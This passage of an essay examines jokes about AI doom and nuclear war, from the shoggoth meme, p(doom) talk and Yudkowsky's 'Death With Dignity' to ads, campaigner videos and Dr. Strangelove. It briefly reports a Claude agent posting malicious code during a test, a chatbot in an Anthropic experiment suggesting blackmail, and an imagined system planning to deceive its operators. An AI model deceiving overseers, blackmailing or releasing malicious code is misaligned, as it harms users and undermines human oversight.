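On this reading, the joke is a warning about officials who use a model to decide a case and can't explain the decision, rather than about a machine revolt. Farrell thinks people who understood this would stop worrying about a coming "Singularity", in which machines surpass humanity, because the real one began with industrial society. The argument explains well why large systems feel monstrous. It is weaker as a reason to dismiss AI doom, because it depends on the claim that language models, like markets, can't make choices on their own behalf. That was easier to accept in 2023, when most models only answered questions. The Claude agent in Field's account may still have no wishes of its own, but it posted malicious code during a test, so it isn't much like a library catalog.

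The shoggoth meme has outlasted most internet jokes. Lambert's course materials, the RLHF Book, include a photo of shoggoth stickers from a party at NeurIPS, a big AI conference, in December 2025. The accompanying lecture says the meme is stronger than ever but is now less about human feedback than about how little anyone understands these models. The meme's audience still likes the monster but is losing interest in the mask, which carried the technical lesson about human feedback.

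### p(doom) as small talk

Asking for somebody's p(doom) works as small talk because almost any number is an acceptable answer, and people can then ask for the reasons behind it. In April 2022 a user of LessWrong, the rationalist forum that Yudkowsky co-founded, mentioned believing that humanity had about a 30 percent chance of success. This fascinated another user, who had mostly met people who thought the chance was tiny or that things would probably be fine. The second user listed five gloomy beliefs, starting with "Some fool is going to build a mind", and asked which of them the first user rejected. The first user answered that researchers might learn to align AI, meaning to make it want what people want, and that aligned AI could then protect everyone from unaligned AI.

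It doesn't always go so well. Other people in the same discussion spent their time debating whether a "0 percent" chance of survival meant zero, and one decided that it meant zero to about three significant figures. The estimates also vary more than you might expect from the groups that share them. When an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky also co-founded, surveyed colleagues about the risk from AI, the five who replied gave 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Outsiders would call the people at both ends of that range doomers, though the lowest estimate leaves humanity a one-in-three chance and the highest leaves it one in fifty.

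Yudkowsky himself has been wary of such figures. He wrote in 2021 that he avoided giving probabilities for the year human-level AI would arrive because he feared his stated numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions". The same worry applies to a p(doom) improvised at a party. These are written exchanges between people who chose to join a forum about the subject, though, and people who trade numbers over drinks may never discuss their reasons.

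### "Death With Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He imagined a researcher finding signs in a system's vast tables of numbers that it may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do about it, but nobody knows, rival companies are close behind, and the project goes ahead. He thought it would at least look better "on our tombstone" if someone had given the warning.

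He then defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving), so anyone who works for dignity is working for survival. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 50 to 67 percent adds a bit, and so does going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Both of the last two figures round to zero, which explains his line about a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%".

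The unit also had a serious use. One commenter imagined a research breakthrough that cut his own estimate of doom from 20 to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98. Each change is worth slightly more than one bit, even though the first looks much larger. Another commenter pointed out that maximizing dignity can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose people must choose between a certain 0.5 percent chance of survival and a coin toss that leads to either 0.1 or 1 percent. The coin toss is better because it averages 0.55 percent, but its average log odds are worse. A third explained that dignity was only meant to keep people motivated from day to day, and that in the long run they should still aim for the highest probability of survival.

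Most of the essay is advice on how to behave when the odds look this bad. Yudkowsky told readers not to adopt a comforting assumption just because everyone would die if it were false, since people who keep doing this end up planning for a world that doesn't exist. He also told them not to lie to keep spirits up, not to abandon their ethics for a clever scheme, and to have their breakdowns in private. He reasoned that if an unexpected hope did appear, only people who had stayed honest and clear-headed could use it.

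### Why the date mattered

Yudkowsky wrote the advice as answers to imaginary questioners, and the last of them points out the date and asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" he replies, and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. When the questioner is relieved, he answers that only they can decide which mental world to live in, and that they should decide by working out what is true. The ambiguity was deliberate. He had explained just beforehand that plain talk about doom might panic some people, and that they should have "an easy line of retreat".

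Readers kept asking what he meant, and a colleague at MIRI eventually posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of its leaders, had endorsed. The colleague wrote that only two parts of the essay were jokes. One was the title, because it sounded comical and because a high estimate of doom isn't a strategy. The other was the answer about April Fools' Day, which more or less pretended that the rest was a joke. Everything else, according to the colleague, was Yudkowsky's honest opinion in his usual loose style, in which "0%" didn't mean exactly zero. The colleague also denied that the essay was a preview of something Yudkowsky might say later.

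### How readers took it

Some readers concluded that MIRI had given up. One asked, "completely seriously", how forum members could help with the new strategy. Another demanded to know whether this was MIRI's policy and whether Yudkowsky had stopped trying. A computer science student at MIT, who was choosing a specialty with two friends, reported that the essay had persuaded two of the three not to work on AI safety. The endorsed clarification called it obviously false that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, but the argument continued. One side listed what readers must have missed to believe this, and the other replied that thoughtful people were using "giving up" in a different sense.

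Others were distressed. The essay brought one reader to tears. Another said it was like an anime hero telling everyone there was no hope, and that they personally planned to go drinking. One critic thought it was mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity on such a subject, and knew three people who had lost most of a day trying to put the essay out of their minds.

The essay had the opposite effect on some readers. One felt calmer and thought it was nice to be frank. Another sent it to their father, who knew nothing about AI and replied that no one gets out alive and that they should pray, which somehow helped. A third said the essay had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they could no longer assume that experts had the problem under control. A later commenter guessed from occasional conversations that most people who entered the field in the following year did so mainly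 because of the essay, but ChatGPT came out in the same year and may also have drawn people in.

These comments show that one text can frighten, soothe, recruit and put off different people, but not how many reacted in each way. The commenters chose to read a long essay on a specialist forum and then write about it, so anyone who laughed and closed the page is missing. Nobody measured readers' worry or plans beforehand, so even the student's friends may already have been leaning toward another career.

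Several people joked back. One predicted that a third world war would speed up the AI race, so that machines would turn everyone into tiny American and Chinese flags instead of paperclips. Another consoled Yudkowsky by saying he might have failed even with the endless repeated days of the film *Groundhog Day*, given how long its hero needs just to win over Andie MacDowell. Yudkowsky replied that he had found it somewhat comforting that he couldn't see how to win even with one restart. His reply comes close to supporting the most favorable claim about gallows humor, that it can comfort people who still expect the worst. But he was comforted by the thought that the problem had been too hard for him, which had evidently occurred to him before anyone mentioned the film.

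### Whether ambiguity protected him

One critic suspected that the joking tone gave Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support. The tone gave him little protection, since readers still criticized him as someone who meant what he said, and his colleagues had to explain which parts he meant. A more sympathetic commenter thought the ambiguity served readers who would prefer not to believe him, and called it "collusion" instead of a lie because both sides wanted it. Another thought it was honest to make clear that nobody could tell what he believed. Opponents answered that a person who announces "April Fools" is claiming to have stopped joking, so a false statement at that point is a lie. They doubted that nine in ten readers had seen through it.

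The harm to understanding is easier to see. Most of the confused readers in this discussion took the essay's joke title for a real change of policy, whereas message discounting predicts that they would dismiss the essay. Discounting may have been common too, but readers who dismissed the essay had no reason to stay and comment.

The essay's April Fools' Day date was only part of the problem. Yudkowsky had already written in November 2021, without joking, about "trying to die with more dignity". A reader on another forum later objected to the word "dignity" in an article by Soares that had nothing to do with April Fools' Day. Someone who defended the phrase there apologized for the distress, agreed that the original essay shouldn't have been framed as an April Fools' piece, and suggested a browser tool to replace "dignity" with something sillier. To measure the effect of the ambiguity alone,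 an experimenter would have to show some readers the same essay with a plain title and the date April 2.

### Rival slogans

Many of the replies criticized the mood without disputing the gloomy forecast. In the best-known one, the writer opened with an obscenity, then said they wanted "a catgirl volcano lair" rather than dignity and wouldn't fight as hard for anything less. Other forum users parodied the title, as in a post called "Death with Awesomeness".

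*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes a more sober alternative from the card game Magic. A player who is losing badly knows that most draws lead to defeat, but keeps watching for the few cards, called outs, that could still win. It also reminds readers who hoped Yudkowsky had been joking that he had said basically all of it on other days of the year. One forum user doubted that anyone could tell from the new slogan what to do, and worried that people liked it mainly because it was less depressing than the old one.

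## Jokes by the public, companies and critics of AI doom

Most people who joke about AI doom have never heard of "Death With Dignity" or its rival slogans. People make these jokes while typing questions into chatbots, and film stars make them in commercials. Campaigners use them to get people to worry about AI, and other people use them to mock the campaigners. The jokes share much the same picture of a machine turning on people, but some who tell them are admitting that the danger might be real, while others are dismissing it.

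### Saying please to a chatbot

A common joke is that people should thank ChatGPT so that it will spare them when the robots take over. Future, which publishes the technology site TechRadar, measured how many people give this reason in a December 2024 survey of 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that about half the respondents used AI, and that 67 percent of the American users and 71 percent of the British ones were polite to it. Most of the polite users said they were polite because it was nice or the right thing to do. The other 18 percent in the US and 17 percent in Britain were polite because of a possible uprising. They make up about 12 percent of AI users in each country, or roughly 60 people in total. TechRadar calls them 12 percent of respondents, but about half the respondents didn't use AI, so the true share is closer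 to 6 percent.

The survey doesn't show how many of the 60 were joking. The two reasons add up to 100 percent, so people apparently had to pick one, and someone who says please out of habit might have picked the uprising because it was the funnier answer. One of TechRadar's writers suspected that many people are "subconsciously scared of what the future holds", but the figures can't show that either. Talker Research asked 2,000 people a more direct question, and 39 percent thought that our past behavior toward AI would one day count in some way. The wording could cover companies keeping records as well as robots taking revenge. Still, more people seem to half believe the joke's premise than give it as their reason for saying please.

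Unlike most jokes about AI doom, the one about saying "please" to AI involves something people actually do. Typing "please" takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even for someone who puts the chance of an uprising at one in a million. People who make the joke are admitting that the chance isn't zero, which some of them wouldn't say seriously. But they also replace the danger with a milder one, in which the machine remembers who was nice. In Witte's terms, politeness is a response that anyone can carry out but that wouldn't work in the kind of takeover Christiano describes, so a person who took the joke half seriously could feel safer without being any safer.

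Some people joke about an AI takeover and immediately add that they are joking. 10 Play's *OpenAI CEO Says Users Saying 'Please & Thank You' Costs It Millions* recommends treating robots respectfully so that they remember it when they take over, then adds, "Kidding, of course." Few readers would have taken the advice seriously, so the writer may have added the disclaimer to deny a real worry.

That article was about a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On April 15, 2025, a user of X wondered how much money the company had lost in electricity costs because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Altman's reply the next day, as Latin Times quotes it, was "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". BGR connected the last three words with memes about an AI apocalypse. If that is what he meant, he was making the same joke as his customers, though unlike them he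 has some say in what his company builds.

### Executives and advertisers

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups. He joked at a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be "great companies". The line is funny because "in the meantime" makes extinction sound like a scheduling problem. Altman states the danger more bluntly than most campaigners would, then carries on as though it changed nothing, much like Sloterdijk's cynic.

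In the same interview, however, Altman said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, calculated that the $100 billion was four orders of magnitude more than the Future of Life Institute, a leading funder, was giving in grants. A cynic in Sloterdijk's sense wouldn't have called for such spending. People still quote the joke, which on its own gives a misleading impression of what Altman was willing to support. A column in Capital Brief calls it ill-advised if he was joking, and sets it beside his serious remark in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

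Altman has since complained about this kind of talk. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him saying on a 2026 podcast that many people who build AI had been announcing that they had a 25 percent chance of destroying the world and planned to race ahead anyway, before somebody worse did. He thought this made AI seem "really scary" and that the field had explained the technology's benefits badly. His own 2015 line has the same structure, with "great companies" as the reason to go ahead.

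Amazon told a more reassuring version in a February 2026 Super Bowl commercial for Alexa+, its AI home assistant. The actor Chris Hemsworth calmly carries a giant snake into his house, then panics when he finds his wife, Elsa Pataky, chatting with Alexa+. "She'll act like real buddy-buddies, and then try to kill us," he says, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Twists AI Phobia In Super Bowl Ad*. Alexa+ asks how, and he pictures the garage door beheading him, the pool cover trapping him underwater and a bear attacking him. Alexa+ then says he seems tense and wins him over by offering to book him a massage with a cinnamon scrub.

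Amazon wanted viewers to reach Hemsworth's conclusion, that the assistant is merely helpful. DesignRush's *Chris Hemsworth Fears Alexa+ Is Out to Get Him*, an article for people in advertising, advises advertisers to exaggerate a fear until it loses its power, set it in an ordinary home, and repeat it. The article praises the commercial for letting people "laugh at the fear without being asked to confront it directly". People who criticize jokes about doom object to this avoidance, which the article recommends as good technique. The commercial also fits Carroll's account of what makes a monster comic, since Hemsworth only imagines the murders.

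The script never answers Hemsworth's objection. He predicts that Alexa+ will act like a friend first, and it then does, so a suspicious viewer could take the massage as confirmation. The law professor Daniel Solove wrote that he had mistaken the commercial for a promotion for *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. In *Super Bowl ads go for silliness, tears and nostalgia* (Durbin, Anderson and Grantham-Philips, 2026), the marketing professor Tim Calkins suspects that Amazon meant the commercial to be funny but that it "might reinforce some people's very real concerns about AI". Amazon had laid off 16,000 corporate workers a few days earlier, which gave some viewers a more pressing reason to fear AI than being killed by a garage door, but the commercial didn't mention job losses.

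How the joke affected viewers' fear is unknown. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) cites an analysis by the media-monitoring company Meltwater that found nearly half the online mentions of AI commercials at that Super Bowl were negative, a far higher share than for the game's commercials overall. That figure covers all the AI advertisers together, and some critics were complaining about lazy advertising. AI commercials accounted for only 6 percent of online mentions of the game's commercials.

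### Campaigners who want the joke to frighten

Campaigners have a harder task than Amazon, because they need people to laugh and still be worried afterward. Some volunteers keep an online index of AI safety memes, most of them from an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, because they believe a good meme makes a point memorable and easy to share. Other campaigners pay people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular program SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. One collaboration is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From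 Killing You", which applies the language of diet advertisements to human extinction. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the group uses this strategy because there is a "massive awareness gap" among the public, who now get much of their information from online creators.

The most deliberately silly of these projects was Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp that brought nearly 60 video creators to Berkeley, California, in July 2026. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, participants had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave the house, and the website was in rainbow-colored Comic Sans. Wyn, a participant, thought that people who understood AI weren't "goofy and engaging" enough to explain it. The organizers tried hard to convince the creators that they didn't need to mention AI at all. They wanted the creators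 to build audiences who trusted them, and hoped to know a few celebrities they could call on later. One organizer, keltan, who works at MIRI, wanted the project to get more views per dollar than ordinary advertising.

Some of them worried about whether this was honest. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, ratorthodox distinguished between presentation that makes an argument more convincing, which seemed regrettable, and presentation that gets people to look at the argument, which seemed mostly fine. The distinction is useful, but a joke can do both, because someone who likes a comedian may be readier to believe what the comedian believes, whatever the argument.

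These creators sometimes reached large audiences with videos that didn't carry the warning. The most-watched video from the bootcamp was about a woman confessing to her best friend that she had texted her ex-boyfriend. Another participant got more than 6 million views by correcting false claims about how much water data centers use, which defends AI companies against a complaint. Most participants' videos didn't go viral. A channel described in a funding request on Manifund reached 1.3 million views in four weeks with videos about AI safety, but it wasn't obviously comic.

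Frightening messages seem to attract attention at least as well as jokes. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded a research group, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." They usually swear and ask to hear more. These are personal anecdotes, and neither man compared a funny version of a message with a serious one, but they suggest that the public will listen to serious warnings too.

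A video's view count doesn't show how many viewers believed its warning. Even the presenter may not be persuaded. Hank Green, the host associated with SciShow, made the sponsored episode but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that, while he takes the warnings seriously, he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The name Plz Don't Kill Us was meant as an earnest plea, but a stranger could easily take it for another robot joke. Some of the bootcamp's posters at a protest in San Francisco were harder to misread. "Even the CEOs will die" is a joke of sorts, but it also makes the claim that wealth and inside knowledge won't protect anyone, which people can dispute.

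The silliness also gave opponents something to laugh at. When applications opened, the investor Marc Andreessen called the movement behind the bootcamp "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" funded by dark money. Becca, an opera singer who took part, admitted the protest had made her cringe and said such scenes made the group "very dunkable". CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the organizers, suspected the project could reach only people who already agreed with them, because it offered no moral argument and no real enemy. Most people who are angry about AI resent Silicon Valley for pushing it into their lives, which a funny video about extinction doesn't address.

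### Turing and the pig

Mocking the campaigners' funding or manners doesn't address their warning. Other critics have tried to show that the warning itself is funny, and they can cite as a predecessor Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, published around the end of 2017, describes how newspapers of the 1940s feared that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", that humans would die out as victims of their own inventions, and that machines would take their jobs. An early version of a computer Turing had designed frightened the press nearly as much as the atom bomb.

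Turing wrote that even if people could defend themselves from clever machines by cutting the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He added that the chance of being "superseded by the pig or the rat" threatened them with a similar humiliation. The article takes this as satire on the alarm, partly because he also cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. He teased the optimists too, saying that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet.

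The article builds a serious argument on these jokes. It argues that planning for superhuman AI now is as premature as treating today's space travel as a catastrophic threat to humanity because astronauts may someday bring back an incurable disease from a distant solar system. It also cites Turing, who called the prospect of superhuman AI "remote" and expected at least 100 years to pass before a computer passed his test for thinking. *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) had also cited him against the billionaires who were funding institutes with apocalyptic names.

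Turing may have been less dismissive than these articles suggest. In the 1951 radio talk that contains the line about the pig and the rat, he went on to say that those animals had lived alongside people for a very long time without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, remote but "not astronomically remote", and a reasonable cause of anxiety. On that reading, he compared machines with pigs to show how they differ. The difference has grown since, with ChatGPT appearing about five years after the Oxford University Press article found no reason to doubt his estimate of a hundred years.

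A related argument is that people who fear AI have confused it with a story. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, a blog post, traces the fear to science fiction such as a minor 1965 Arthur C. Clarke story, in which a complex enough system becomes superintelligent almost at once and acquires human traits such as vengefulness and a need to dominate. The author thinks this plot has turned into something close to a religious movement. The criticism fits the overlord line well and also fits Hemsworth's garage door, but it doesn't fit the paperclip maximizer, which isn't vengeful.

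Other critics point out that the world hasn't ended. In *As the Doomsayers Grin* (Potts, 2026), a comic serial on a small website, a professor wakes to find that humanity has "once again failed to become extinct", and is glad because he has already bought groceries for the week. This is fair mockery of anyone who named a date that has passed, but it isn't evidence against a future danger, because only survivors can tell the joke, however high the risk was.

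### Fifty blunders

The critics' best case is that people who laugh at AI know what these systems get wrong every day, and people who fear an apocalypse miss it. This argument doesn't require AI to be harmless. Three ethnographers in Belgrade, Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026), develop it in detail in *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*. They collected jokes about AI errors in 2024 and 2025 from Facebook, Instagram and lists that they found by searching for phrases such as "AI fails" and "AI disasters". The lists held more than a hundred examples, about fifty of them distinct. They sorted these by theme, and separately read articles warning of an AI apocalypse.

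Many of the jokes are about AI's mistakes. ChatGPT identifies a picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek as the Mona Lisa, Google's chatbot suggests adding gasoline to spaghetti sauce to make it spicier, and image generators draw hands with six fingers. Chinese social media users filmed themselves imitating the impossible movements in AI-generated videos. Other jokes involve tricking a chatbot into making a mistake. A popular Serbian prank uses a song lyric in which a man wanders all night "pa se napio", meaning "and then got drunk". Written as "pas Enapio", the phrase seems to mention a dog ("pas") called Enapio. Asked about the dog's breed, ChatGPT answered that Enapio was a mongrel and that the singer had chosen the name herself.

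A third theme is ridicule of people and organizations that trusted AI too much. A lawyer cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Two American newspapers printed a summer reading list that included books that did not exist. New York City's AI adviser told business owners they could keep some of their workers' tips and serve food that rodents had nibbled.

Trifunović and colleagues explain all this with Carroll's theory. The blunders make a frightening thinking machine seem harmless, leaving an odd combination of machine and clown. People also enjoy the contrast between companies' grand claims for AI and its advice about gasoline, and they feel superior when they trick it. But the fear can return just as easily, this time with good reason, when people remember that hospitals, courts and newspapers are adopting AI.

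Trifunović and colleagues conclude that ridicule expresses more realistic risks than apocalyptic fear does. The cases of invented court decisions and nibbled food were real, whereas they regard the apocalypse as hypothetical. They add that technology companies and some experts spread the story of the apocalypse, while ordinary users came up with the jokes after trying the products. In their view, jokes warn many people because they spread quickly, and make society more careful with AI and possibly readier to demand regulation. They would also like to widen the term "existential risk" to cover threats to the lives and stability of particular people or communities, because they think the narrow meaning makes every other harm sound minor.

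### Whether ridicule makes people careful

This is a good account of what the jokes contain. But Trifunović and colleagues didn't study audiences, so they can't show that the jokes make people more careful. They didn't ask, for example, whether people who had laughed at the gasoline recipe were more likely to check a chatbot's next answer. According to the titles of two lists they used as sources, chatbots' fails "prove we're safe from robot overlords (for now)" and the robots won't be taking over anytime soon. A reader could learn from these lists both to distrust chatbots' recipes and to stop worrying about AI doom. The researchers write that ridicule doesn't soften people's perception of risk, but also that it calls the apocalyptic risk into question, and both statements can be true only if they refer to different risks.

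The way they gathered the material also matters, because searching for "AI fails" turns up incompetent machines and misses jokes like Hemsworth's, in which the machine is far too capable. The strongest examples of humor as a warning, including the lawyer and the New York adviser, come from a business magazine's list of AI disasters. Readers may well laugh at that list, but the warning would be just as clear if they didn't.

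Their evidence that fear of an apocalypse does harm is weaker still. They say the head of the 2025 AI summit in Paris dismissed apocalyptic risks as science fiction, and the summit then neglected serious discussion of any kind of AI safety. They blame people who had promoted the idea of an apocalypse, but by their own account the dismissal led to the neglect. They also cite a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which respondents worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. But the study also found that hearing about extinction didn't reduce respondents' concern about immediate harms, which counts against the idea that one fear crowds out the other.

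Mocking AI's blunders is also a weak reply to warnings about AI doom because the blunders change. Six-fingered hands in AI images were funny in 2023 and are much rarer now. Warnings of a takeover concern future systems that can plan and act, so a list of older systems' mistakes can't refute them. The Claude agent that posted malicious code wasn't amusingly stupid. Silly mistakes also don't show that a system is weak at everything else, since a program can misread a cartoon and still break into a computer network.

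Trifunović and colleagues could answer that they never relied on AI staying stupid. Their main worry is that people trust it too much, and rarer errors could make this worse. Everyone notices gasoline in a recipe, but users stop checking a system that is right 99 times out of 100, and the invented cases looked real enough for the lawyer to put before a judge. Jokes about AI's mistakes may go stale as it improves, but jokes about people who believe those mistakes should last as long as people keep believing them. They could add that ridicule keeps up with the technology because people stop sharing jokes about faults they no longer see, whereas forecasts of an apocalypse have no such check.

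That defense works for everyday harms. It also means that when people stop joking about AI's blunders, nobody will be able to tell from that whether AI has become safe or only more competent. To find out whether ridicule makes people careful, a researcher could show one group a list of AI fails and another group something unrelated, give everyone a chatbot's answer containing a mistake, and count how many in each group check it. Asking both groups how much they worry about human extinction would show whether the jokes had also lowered that worry.

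## Jokes about nuclear war

People were joking about nuclear weapons, another technology that might end humanity, as early as August 1945. Historians have also traced the protest against these weapons since then, including long stretches when it almost stopped. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, recalls that "atomic" jokes, "atomic" drinks and "atomic" sales appeared soon after the bombing of Hiroshima. Many of these probably just borrowed an exciting new word. The best-known jokes about everyone dying came later, after the United States and the Soviet Union had built hydrogen bombs about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

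### Tom Lehrer's songs

Tom Lehrer, a mathematician who wrote and sang comic songs, was already joking about the bomb in his early days at Harvard. *Tom Lehrer's memorable revue session*, in Physics Today, quotes a cheerful song about relativity from his physics revue. It ends with what listeners should blame if an atom bomb turns them into debris. In 1953 he paid $15 for studio time and recorded an album. Radio stations wouldn't play it, so he sold it on campus for $3.

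Tom Lehrer's best-known song about extinction, "We Will All Go Together When We Go" (1959), parodies a revival hymn. Religious visions of the end usually promise a better world afterward, but secular ones, according to *Secular apocalyptic themes in nuclear era* (2012), tend to be pessimistic and absurd because nothing follows. Lehrer kept the hymn's good cheer but offered a different consolation, that if everyone dies at once, nobody will be left to grieve. "When the air becomes uranious, we will all go simultaneous," he sings in OPB's *Tom Lehrer Live in Copenhagen 1967*, to applause. Unlike Freud's condemned man, who could have told himself that the world would go on without him, Lehrer's singer takes comfort from the fact that it won't. To get the joke, a listener has to accept that a nuclear war would leave no survivors, which the government's shelter program implicitly denied.

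Two songs from 1965 have narrower targets. In "So Long, Mom", a young man leaving to fight in World War III promises to look for his mother when the war ends in an hour and a half. "Wernher von Braun" is about the engineer who built rockets for Hitler and then for the US Army. In the song, he says that where the rockets come down is not his department.

Cobban recalls in *Revisiting Tom Lehrer's 'nuclear' songs* that Lehrer's records appealed to supporters of the anti-nuclear movement. She recommends them today for informing people about nuclear risk and relieving the stress of thinking about it. Campaigners still like them. In *Tom Lehrer*, Fedewa (2012) shared the extinction song on the website of Ploughshares, which funds work against nuclear weapons. But these listeners already opposed the bomb, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that Lehrer persuaded anyone else.

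### *Dr. Strangelove*

Stanley Kubrick based his comedy *Dr. Strangelove* on a serious thriller by Peter George. In both, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, unaware that the Soviets have built a system that will retaliate automatically. In the thriller, humanity survives and the president vows to work for peace. In the film, which opened in January 1964, one bomber gets through, and mushroom clouds rise while Vera Lynn sings "We'll Meet Again".

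The main joke in *Dr. Strangelove* rests on a real argument about deterrence. A country can threaten to destroy both its attacker and itself, but the attacker may not believe the threat, because a sane leader would have no reason to carry it out once attacked. A doomsday machine that nobody can switch off makes the threat believable. Lindley (2009), a political scientist, uses the scene in which Strangelove explains this to teach students about deterrence. The machine deters nobody unless other countries know about it, and the Soviet leader has been saving the announcement for the following Monday. Lindley grants that a single slip-up in a film may not be a fair reason to condemn such machines. But a viewer who follows the joke learns why strategists took the idea seriously and what could go wrong with it. As with the paperclip maximizer, the machine causes disaster by doing exactly what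 people built it to do.

Kubrick researched Dr. Strangelove carefully, and by Boyer's account he owned 70 or 80 books on nuclear strategy. The strategist Herman Kahn had discussed automatic retaliation, which the film depicts, in print before rejecting it. The Air Force objected that its crews would attack only after receiving a second order confirming the first. Kubrick opened the film with a notice giving the Air Force's position, followed by a deadpan assurance that none of the characters represented real people.

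*The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) describes the Air Force's own film, "SAC Command Post", a documentary about the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and missiles. The film shows the telephones, codes and procedures that were supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch. Burr found no evidence that anyone ever screened it, and suspects that a film advertising readiness for nuclear war didn't suit President Johnson's wish for calmer relations with Moscow. The film doesn't mention that President Eisenhower's administration had begun to authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. *Dr. Strangelove* was more accurate on this point, since its general exploits a plan of this kind.

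Some journalists were as annoyed as the Air Force. According to Cracked's *The Pentagon Worried That a Classic Comedy Might Have the Same Effect*, Chalmers Roberts of the Washington Post called the film "an outrageous effort to deal in satire with nuclear war" and thought it served Communist purposes. A newspaper column in the CIA's files complained that Americans were lining up to see villains in uniform while hearing almost nothing about the people who kept them safe. Admirers found the film harsh too. The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History* quotes the magazine's description of it as "a cold blade of scorn against the spectator's throat".

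These reactions show that people in Washington expected *Dr. Strangelove* to influence the public, but not that its jokes were what worried them. The Air Force seems to have started its documentary in 1963, before the film opened, and meant it to answer *Fail-Safe* as well, a humorless novel about an accidental attack. Officials had also objected to *On the Beach*, a bleak 1959 film in which the last survivors of a nuclear war wait for the fallout. Eisenhower's civil-defense director told the Cabinet that it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so discouraged people from preparing.

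*Fail-Safe* also became a film in 1964, but comparing it with Kubrick's is a weak test of whether a funny or a serious version has more influence. Boyer says that the serious film didn't capture the public imagination and that Kubrick's became the classic, but elsewhere in the same book he says both attracted large audiences. Kubrick's film also came out first, so audiences for *Fail-Safe* had already seen the story as a joke. Becoming a classic is a poor measure of influence, since people can quote a film for decades without changing their minds about anything in it.

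### Civil defense as comedy

The humor in *The Atomic Cafe* (1982) comes from material that nobody meant to be funny. Jayne Loader, Kevin Rafferty and Pierce Rafferty assembled it from newsreels, military training films and civil-defense films of the 1940s and 1950s, and added no narrator. In one civil-defense film, a cartoon turtle named Bert teaches schoolchildren to "duck and cover" when they see the flash.

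The calm tone of this material was government policy. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) describes a panel of experts that American officials set up in 1956 to study how the public would react to the risk of annihilation. The panel recommended "calm deliberation" and fewer images of disaster. It warned that too much awareness of annihilation would make people want to avoid nuclear war no matter what they had to give up. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this sort of reassurance nuclear "normality", because it presented preparing for nuclear war as sensible and alarm about it as a lack of courage.

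The film has no narrator, so the filmmakers let viewers notice for themselves how badly the reassurances matched the danger of the weapon. Viewers might then have become more suspicious of what officials were telling them in 1982. Or they might have felt superior to the gullible people of the 1950s and assumed that nobody could fool them in the same way. The film allows both reactions, and viewers' laughter wouldn't show which one they were having.

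### Psychic numbing

Lifton's main idea about the nuclear age, which he called psychic numbing, came from his own reaction to interviewing survivors in Hiroshima. Truthdig's *The Examination of Evil* describes how after a few sessions he was anxious, sleepless and preoccupied with death. Within days the anxiety lifted and he could work efficiently. He still thought the bombing just as terrible, but he had stopped responding to it. He compared this to the detachment a surgeon needs to operate.

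Robert Jay Lifton defines numbing as a diminished capacity or inclination to feel, and applies it to everyone who lives with nuclear weapons (Columbia University, *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*). People learned that hydrogen bombs could end the world, then pushed the knowledge out of awareness without ever quite losing it. He thought officials encouraged numbing but that it would have happened without them. He argued that some nuclear fear is appropriate because numb people do nothing about the danger. He told Public Seminar that protest movements help people break out of numbing, and that complacency is never as great as it looks. Lifton (2025) describes anxiety and numbing as alternating in trauma survivors, so someone who seems calm one day may not be calm the next.

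Numbing would be hard to detect in a survey that asked only about perceived risk, because a numb person could give the same estimate of the danger as a frightened one. If jokes about AI doom numb people, the jokes should reduce their worry and action but leave their p(doom) about the same.

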